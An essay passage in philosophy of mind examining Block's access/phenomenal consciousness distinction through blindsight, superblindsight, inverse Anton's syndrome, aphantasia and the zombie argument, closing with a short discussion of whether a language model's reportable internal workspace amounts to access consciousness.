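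Block also argues that information can be fairly rich without being experienced. Weiskrantz reported that DB's acuity in parts of his blind field was, in some circumstances, better than in his sighted field. Block notes in his original paper that acuity in blindsight improves further from where the patient is looking, whereas in normal sight it gets worse. He imagines a patient with fairly good acuity in the blind field whose sighted field then deteriorates until he can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark there. The blind field would provide more information, but the patient would presumably experience only the light and dark.

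This example is weaker than the first. DB's blind field had better acuity in some places, but it was not necessarily richer overall, as he had trouble distinguishing even simple shapes there. The word "presumably" also introduces an assumption that is in dispute. Dennett could say that if the patient used the information from his blind field freely enough, he would experience it, and anyone who thinks blindsight is degraded conscious vision would say that he experiences it already.

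Block's other example comes from prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces caused by brain damage. A few patients with the condition respond faster to a name when they see a related person's face. Princess Diana's face, for example, speeds up their responses to Prince Charles's name, even though they insist they have no idea whose face it is. Block says the information that the face is Diana's is moderately rich but not experienced. This counts against equating experience with richness. However, the patients still see the face and only fail to recognise it, and the unrecognised identity affects little besides the speed of their responses. Dennett's view also considers how much influence a content has, so he need not expect the patients to be conscious of whose face it is.

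Block therefore considers adding access to richness. If experience required content that was both rich and accessible, we would not experience light and dark with our eyes closed, because that content is accessible but poor. If either richness or access were enough, we would experience things that we do not. In a 1973 study by Cooper and Shepard, people practised rotating mental images until it became automatic. They then reported no experience of images, although their performance suggested that they were still using the same ones. People also have many detailed beliefs that they are not thinking about and do not experience.

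Dennett could also say, though Block does not discuss this option, that richness and influence trade off, so that poor content is experienced if it influences the person enough. Light through closed eyelids can make someone turn away, wake up or wonder what time it is. But the superblindsighter can also reason from the fact that there is an X and act on it. To explain why he does not experience the X, Dennett would have to show that this information influences him less than the light influences the person with closed eyes. Otherwise Dennett would have to say that the superblindsighter's report is mistaken.

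### What Block concedes

Block nevertheless thinks that Dennett is "on to something". He allows that rich content is plausibly enough for experience in humans, so that anyone who could describe the orange X in such detail from a glance would also have a visual experience of it. But he doesn't think this is a conceptual truth, because the idea of someone who had the content without the experience is coherent. He suggests that Dennett's examples are persuasive because they make us think of picture-like representations, which are hard to imagine having without experience. He thinks the patient who sees only that there is an X also puzzles us because we wrongly assume that a mental image must have a definite size, colour and typeface, as a photograph does.

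This concession matters for Dennett's newspaper reader, because if a real patient became that good, Block would have reason to believe that he was seeing again, whatever the patient said about it. Dennett is also right that the superblindsighter's description of his two fields is poor evidence of a separate difference in experience, because the fields differ so much in content. But he does not establish that richness is the only other thing that matters, or that rich content without experience is inconceivable. The example of closed eyes refutes the first claim, and he had admitted in 1993 that he had no conclusive argument for the second.

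### Would the trained patient still be different?

Jason Holt, in *Blindsight and the Nature of Consciousness* (2003), doubts that a trained patient could match a sighted person. As Jared Butler explains Holt's argument in *What Blindsight Can See* (2010), the patient might make the same judgements about objects on both sides, but he would not give the same account of how he reached them. If he can tell his two fields apart, they do not function in exactly the same way, and if he can't, he now has normal vision, not blindsight. Holt compares this with dice, which we can recognise as cubes by sight or by touch, though we can easily tell which sense we are using.

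Butler replies that it does not matter whether we still call the patient blindsighted. Dennett wanted to show that the patient would regain consciousness, and Butler argues that someone who has lost all the impairments of blindsight has done so. He adds that a physical difference between two people is irrelevant if it never shows in their behaviour. To make the patient's consciousness seem more obvious, Butler imagines him crying when he recognises his favourite Picasso in his blind field, and later complaining about the shade of yellow in an unfamiliar Warhol portrait.

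Butler is right about the label, but he does not deal with the difference Holt describes. Saying "I don't see it, I just know" is behaviour, so if a patient says this about only one field, the two fields do differ in function. Dennett could accept this without much damage to his view. In Holt's own example, two senses function differently but both provide conscious experience. The trained patient might likewise be conscious of his blind field in an unfamiliar way, as the users of Bach-y-Rita's device may have been. Christina Behme, in a 2005 review of *Blindsight & The Nature of Consciousness*, also thinks that Holt fails to defeat Dennett, although she credits him with exposing equivocations in Dennett's thought experiments.

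Charles Siewert's challenge avoids Holt's problem by using a much less capable patient. In his 1998 book *The Significance of Consciousness*, he imagines a blindsight patient who can cue herself. According to Josh Weisberg's 2001 review of the book, he then imagines someone with conscious but very blurred vision who can make exactly the same discriminations. Siewert claims that the patient lacks something that the person with blurred vision has. The two get the same information, so the comparison meets Dennett's demand for equally rich content, though the content is poor in both cases. It also suggests an answer to Dennett's claim that the difference would be baffling when the content is so poor, because most people know what it is like to see something very indistinctly and can contrast that with having a reliable hunch.

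Siewert (2003), in *First-Person Reflection and Hidden Physical Features*, calls his patient Belinda and asks readers to conceive of being her. This does not require a vivid mental picture. Leaving one side of a picture blank would not be enough, because failing to imagine an experience is different from conceiving of its absence. He worries that if we think about Belinda from the outside, we will ask what evidence an observer would have for her experience and then mistake that evidence for the experience itself. This also explains well what goes wrong when Dennett moves from how we test for experience to what experience is.

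Siewert was answering the philosopher Gene Witmer, who asked why readers could not just check the description of Belinda for contradictions without taking anyone's point of view. Siewert replies that they might then use a concept of experience so limited that they could learn nothing from it about what is possible. If our concept were that limited, we could not even object to someone who defined experience as responding to stimuli and concluded that a Venus flytrap has a sense of touch. Siewert says that he can conceive of Belinda and that anyone who thinks she is impossible has to explain why, but he does not claim to have proved that she is possible.

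Weisberg objects that, to challenge different theories of consciousness, Siewert has to keep adding to Belinda's abilities. By the end, Siewert is asking us to imagine two identical beings, only one of which is conscious, which is the familiar and very controversial zombie argument. This is a serious problem for the more elaborate versions of the case, but not for the original comparison between a hunch and blurred vision. That comparison makes clear sense of the idea of knowing a simple fact about the blind field without experiencing it. When Siewert put a similar case to Dennett in 1993, Dennett agreed that he could imagine having accurate hunches about an X without any visual experience. The comparison gives much less support to the idea that someone could read a newspaper that way.

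## Can there be access without experience, in a patient or in a zombie?

Block and Siewert needed only imaginary patients, but a real superblindsighter would be far better evidence that access can occur without experience. Researchers have suggested several candidates, but it is doubtful whether any of them both has the unprompted knowledge and lacks visual experience.

### The candidates

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey described a monkey called Helen, who had lost nearly all of her visual cortex but in some situations still behaved, without prompting, as if she could see. Block points out that she may have been seeing. Some of her visual cortex remained, and she showed these abilities in natural settings, where nobody controlled which part of her retina the stimulus reached. She also seemed to confuse brief tones with visual stimuli, so she may have had experiences more like hearing.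 Humphrey himself noted that she could not recognise shapes at all. The main reason for thinking that Block's imaginary patient lacks experience is the patient's report of seeing nothing, and a monkey cannot give such a report.

The blindsight patient GY sometimes knows, and can say, that a stimulus is present, though not what it is, while insisting that he sees nothing. He knows less than the superblindsighter would, and he also seems to have some kind of sensation at the time. Block wrote that training had given other patients abilities that looked a bit like superblindsight, but that every lead he followed up had failed.

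In 1998 Weiskrantz introduced the name "type 2 blindsight" for cases in which patients report some awareness of the stimulus but do not call it seeing. In type 1 blindsight, patients report no awareness of it. Macpherson (2014), in *The structure of experience, the nature of the visual*, explains that one person can have both types. If a red X moves across the blind field, a patient might be aware of the movement, guess the shape correctly without being aware of it, and be unable even to guess the colour.

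People with type 2 blindsight might be superblindsighters if they know about the stimulus without experiencing it visually. Macpherson discusses a patient, GR, who said "no" when asked whether she could detect stimuli in part of her visual field, but did better than chance at guessing whether a letter there was A, B or C. Morten Overgaard and colleagues then asked her to rate what she saw on a four-point scale. On 33 trials in the damaged part of her field, she reported a clear image 7 times, an almost clear image 11 times, a weak glimpse 12 times and nothing 3 times. Her answers were more accurate when she reported a clearer image, as they were in her intact field.

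Overgaard concludes that GR has visual experience. Berit Brogaard argues that GR has only conscious thoughts about the letters, partly because she holds that visual experience must always include colour, counting black, white and grey as colours. Macpherson doubts this principle. When a cup hides part of a plate, for example, we have some sense of the shape of the hidden part but arguably none of its colour. She also rejects the suggestion that type 2 patients merely have a "feeling", because feelings such as itches are about the body, if they are about anything, and these patients report something moving in front of them. She concludes only that their awareness could be visual.

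GR is not a clear case of a superblindsighter on either answer. If she has visual experience, her access comes with experience. If she only has thoughts, Kobes's objection to Block applies to her, because she may have access to the thought but not to the visual state that caused it.

In *An example of access-consciousness without phenomenal consciousness?*, the neurosurgeon Bogen (1997) suggests a different group, people who have had their cerebral hemispheres surgically disconnected to treat epilepsy. In most of them, only the left hemisphere produces speech. If information reaches only the right hemisphere, the patient denies having it but can still act on it rationally. Bogen, like most people who have worked with these patients, believes that the right hemisphere has its own experience. If that is wrong, he says, the right hemisphere has access without experience. The patient's denial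 does not help us decide, because it comes from the left hemisphere, which never received the information.

Block offered a more promising candidate for access without experience in his 1997 reply to commentators. A man who had lost most of his primary visual cortex could not tell whether a room was dark or lit, and insisted that he was blind. Yet in the upper right of his visual field, he could recognise faces and facial emotions and read single words. When asked how he knew what a word said, he gave answers such as "It clicks". The condition is called inverse Anton's syndrome, because people with Anton's syndrome are blind and insist that they can see. Block found no sign of hysteria in the report, and the man had damage to his parietal lobes, which may have blocked a kind of attention that experience requires. Block thought this might be a real case, the only one he had found in humans,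 and asked readers for their views.

In *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further*, Kauffmann (2004) argues that the man's case is not one of access without experience. One reason is that a small island of his visual cortex had survived and served the region in which he could read, so he may have been seeing there without being able to recognise that he was. Block's reply to Dennett makes this more likely, because Block conceded there that rich content is plausibly enough for experience in humans, and reading words and recognising faces takes fairly rich content. Kauffmann thinks Block should not accept that idea. Without it, the man remains a candidate for access without experience, but it is hard to see what would show that he lacked the experience and not just the ability to notice it.

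### Why Block found the absence striking

If access and experience depended on separate mechanisms, we might expect at least one of the many forms of brain damage to remove experience and spare access. Block therefore thought it striking that nobody had found a clear case, especially since he thought experience without access was easier to find. Someone absorbed in conversation may realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block says this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Bogen notes that if experience can occur without access but never the reverse, a single mechanism could produce both and occasionally lose its connection to thought or action.

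The philosopher David Chalmers (1997) disputes this asymmetry in *Availability*. He replies that the information about the drill was available all along and the person did not use it. He expects that, with a suitable definition of access, access and experience will always occur together in the cases we know of.

Block also considered an everyday example of access without experience. If you lift one object and then another, you may feel the weight of each and just know which is heavier, without experiencing the relation between them. But you base this judgement on two weights you did experience. Superblindsight would be more surprising, because perceptual information would reach reasoning without being experienced at any stage.

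Block's comparison of experience to the water in a hydraulic computer offers one explanation for the lack of real superblindsighters. If human access depends on experience as that computer depends on its water, an injury could produce a superblindsighter only by removing the experience and supplying another way of doing the same work, which brain damage does not usually do. This explanation assumes that experience is like the water, but a functionalist would say that it is more like the calculation, which an electrical computer performs just as well.

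### Images that nobody experiences

Aphantasia is a more recent candidate, and it requires no brain damage. About 1% to 4% of people have it, and they report little or no imagery when they try to picture something. Michel, Block and their colleagues propose that people with aphantasia often have mental images that they do not experience but can use to make decisions. They call this "blank access". If they are right, some real people have access without experience, though the access is to mental images and not to things in view.

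Some people with aphantasia do as well as others at mental rotation, a task in which they decide whether two drawings show the same three-dimensional shape from different angles. Most people take longer when the difference in angle is larger, as if they were turning an image in their minds, and people with aphantasia do too. In another experiment, people had to remember the orientation of a stimulus. Researchers could decode the orientation from activity in the visual cortex equally well in people who reported weak imagery and those who reported strong imagery, and the decoded information predicted performance equally well in both groups.

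Michel and colleagues do not claim that aphantasia is normal imagery without the experience. People with aphantasia are slower at mental rotation, and some use verbal or other strategies. In several studies, when asked to imagine something, they also did not show the usual effects of imagery, such as changes in pupil size or a skin response to an imagined threat. Michel and colleagues suggest that they may not have tried, because forming an image can feel impossible to someone who is never aware of having one. This is plausible, but we can also doubt whether they were using imagery in the tasks they performed well.

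People with aphantasia also volunteer fewer details about their memories. Michel and colleagues explain this by analogy with blindsight: people don't volunteer information they are unaware of having, though forced-choice tests can reveal it. This analogy weakens their case for access, because someone who can produce information only in a forced choice is like an ordinary blindsight patient, whose guesses Block does not count as access. Mental rotation is better evidence, because people do it deliberately and can reason from the result, but they might have access only to the answer and not to the image that produced it.

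In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips (2025) proposes an explanation that does not need unconscious images. Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, distinguishes visual-object imagery, which concerns how things look, from spatial imagery, which concerns where they are and how they are arranged. He thinks most people with aphantasia lack visual-object imagery but still have at least some spatial imagery. On the standard questionnaire, people picture things such as a rising sun and rate how vivid the image is, so someone could get the lowest score, 16 out of 80, and still be good at imagining how things are arranged.

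This fits the tasks on which people with aphantasia do well. In a 2022 study by Pounder and colleagues, people with aphantasia were as accurate as others at mental rotation, at repeating the order in which boxes changed colour, and at working out how many moves it would take to rearrange coloured balls. These tasks are all largely spatial. In another study, people with aphantasia drew fewer objects and less detail when sketching a scene from memory, but they got the positions and sizes right as often as others did.

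Some researchers think that people with aphantasia use no imagery and rely on words instead. In 2022, Knight and colleagues designed a test to make this difficult. They showed people a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern and asked for its orientation nine seconds later. On half of the trials, people also had to memorise a sequence of dots during the delay. Those with the lowest possible imagery score did as well as everyone else. This counts against a purely verbal strategy, but they could have used either unconscious images or spatial imagery.

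Phillips also finds the forced-choice memory evidence weak. Michel and colleagues cite three studies, but one did not use forced choice, and in the other two, people scored so highly on the verbal tests that any difference between the groups would have been hard to detect. But he agrees that people with aphantasia may report less just because they are more cautious. In the drawing study, they were also less likely to add objects that had not been in the scene.

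Phillips explains the results so far better, because nearly all the successes involve position, arrangement or orientation. The case for blank access would be stronger if people with aphantasia could do a task that depended on remembering a shade or texture too subtle to put into words, while denying that they had any image of it.

### The zombie argument

Even if blank access is real, it occurs in people who have plenty of other experiences. The zombies of philosophy have none. Chalmers uses them to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, including those about experience. His argument runs as follows:

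1. We can conceive, without contradiction, of a being that is physically identical to a person but has no experience.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible, even if the laws of nature in our world rule it out.
3. So there could be a world physically identical to ours but without experience.
4. If the physical facts fixed the facts about experience, there could not be such a world.
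5. So the physical facts do not fix the facts about experience.

Let P be a complete physical description of our world and E the statement that someone in it has experience. Physicalism requires □(P → E), meaning that E is true in every possible world where P is true. Step 3 is ◇(P ∧ ¬E), meaning that P is true and E is false in some possible world. These contradict each other, so the dispute is about the first two steps.

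Chalmers defends the first step in his 1997 commentary on Block. He argues that anyone who accepts that access and experience are different concepts should be able to conceive of a silicon being that functions just as we do but has no experience. But the concept of a neuron doesn't imply experience any more than the concept of silicon does, so we should also be able to conceive of a zombie made of the same physical stuff as us.

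This argument needs a zombie that physically matches a sighted person, so it would have an undamaged brain and would say that it saw everything the person saw. The superblindsighter has a damaged brain, can do less with his blind field than a sighted person can, and says that he does not see what is there. Physicalists can easily accept his case, because a physical difference between his brain and a normal one could explain why he lacks the experience.

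Believing that zombies are conceivable gives us no reason to expect real superblindsighters. Chalmers imagines that damage to a separate module for experience stops someone from saying "I am having a blue sensation" but leaves them able to describe blue objects and respond to them normally. He calls this "ultra-superblindsight" and finds it implausible, because our descriptions of objects and our reports of experience agree so well that they probably depend on closely linked processes. He thinks zombies are logically possible, but that in the actual world experience always accompanies the right kind of access.

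### Could a partial zombie become a full one?

We might still try to reach a zombie by gradually improving the superblindsighter. The table compares some stages of this improvement with an ordinary sighted person.

| Imagined being | Same physical make-up? | Same function? | Says it sees the stimulus? | Any experience at all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superblindsighter | No | No | No | Yes |
| Super-duper-blindsighter | No | Nearly | No | Yes |
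| The same patient, but no longer noticing a difference between the fields | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that functions like a person | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zombie that is a physical duplicate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

As long as the patient notices a difference, he can tell us that he does not see what is in the blind field. To make him function exactly like a sighted person, we have to remove that report and have him say, sincerely, that he sees. We then have no evidence from him that experience is missing, and can only stipulate that it is. The stipulation may be coherent, but the earlier patient does not make it more plausible, since he was easy to imagine partly because he could tell us about the difference.

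We could also remove all experience from the superblindsighter's hearing, touch, emotions and thoughts. At most, this would produce a being that functioned like a person without having any experience. To make it a physical duplicate of a person as well, we would have to repair the brain damage that we used to explain the missing experience. Chalmers does not need these steps, because he asks us to conceive of the physical duplicate directly. But accepting the superblindsighter does not commit a reader to Chalmers's first premise.

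### Replies to the zombie argument

Dennett thinks people who claim to conceive of zombies have not thought enough about what a zombie would have to do. In *Consciousness Explained*, he introduced the "zimbo", a zombie that monitors its own internal states, including the states that do the monitoring. A zombie would need this ability to talk about its mind as we do. If you asked a zimbo what it was seeing, it could check its visual states, tell you about them, and tell you how it knew. It would also believe it was conscious. Dennett asks what reason we have for thinking we are any different.

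Someone who believes in zombies can answer that the zimbo is wrong about itself, while we have experiences that show us we are right. But the zimbo would say and judge the same, just as confidently. The example does not show that zombies are contradictory, but it does show that their defenders cannot rely on anything we say or judge about our own experience. The superblindsighter raises no such problem, because he monitors his own states and notices that the two fields differ.

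Functionalists can reject the first premise. If experience consists in what certain states do, a being that functions exactly as we do has experience, and calling it a zombie is a contradiction, even if not an obvious one. Block objects to adopting such a definition just to avoid zombies. Bertrand Russell suggested that the world might have begun five minutes ago, with all the signs of great age. Some philosophers tried to rule this out by defining the past in terms of its present effects, so that "dinosaurs existed" would mean that there are signs of dinosaurs now. Block thinks this was an overreaction, and that defining experience by its function is the same mistake. His objection has less force against functionalists who have independent reasons for their view.

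Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Someone who knew no chemistry could conceive of water without H₂O, but water is H₂O, so there could not be one without the other. Experience might likewise turn out to be a certain kind of brain activity or information processing. Chalmers answers that declaring the two identical solves the problem "by fiat", because we would still not understand why that activity or processing comes with experience. This gap in our understanding is real, but it does not prove the identity false.

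Block finds it conceivable that a robot could match a person computationally and have no experience. He used the superblindsighter because he wanted a less controversial example, so his distinction does not depend on zombies. Chalmers argues that experience cannot help to produce access, because a person's zombie twin would have the same access without it. Block disagrees, and gives the example of a car whose warning light comes on when the fuel runs low. We can imagine that in a magical world a physically identical car also has a mind, and that its wish to tell the driver about the empty tank helps to turn on the light, along with the usual machinery. The ordinary car's light works without a mind, but this does not show that the magical car's mind does nothing.

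This is a good reply to the claim that experience has no function, but it does not answer the main zombie argument. Block allows that the idea of a physical duplicate without experience contains no contradiction. To resist Chalmers's conclusion that physicalism is false, he has to deny that this kind of logical possibility shows what experience is.

AI systems may now have the kind of access that Block gave his imaginary robot. Mudrik and colleagues say that an AI system could have access to its internal states without being conscious. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a workspace in the company's model Claude, made up of a small set of activity patterns that Claude can report on and use in reasoning. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude said the animal had 6 legs instead of 8. Anthropic says this bears on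 access consciousness but does not show that Claude has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache hold that information becomes conscious just by entering such a workspace, and they suspect that people who demand a further ingredient are still influenced by dualism. They nevertheless advise caution in comparing Claude with humans, partly because it has no body and no lasting memory of past events.
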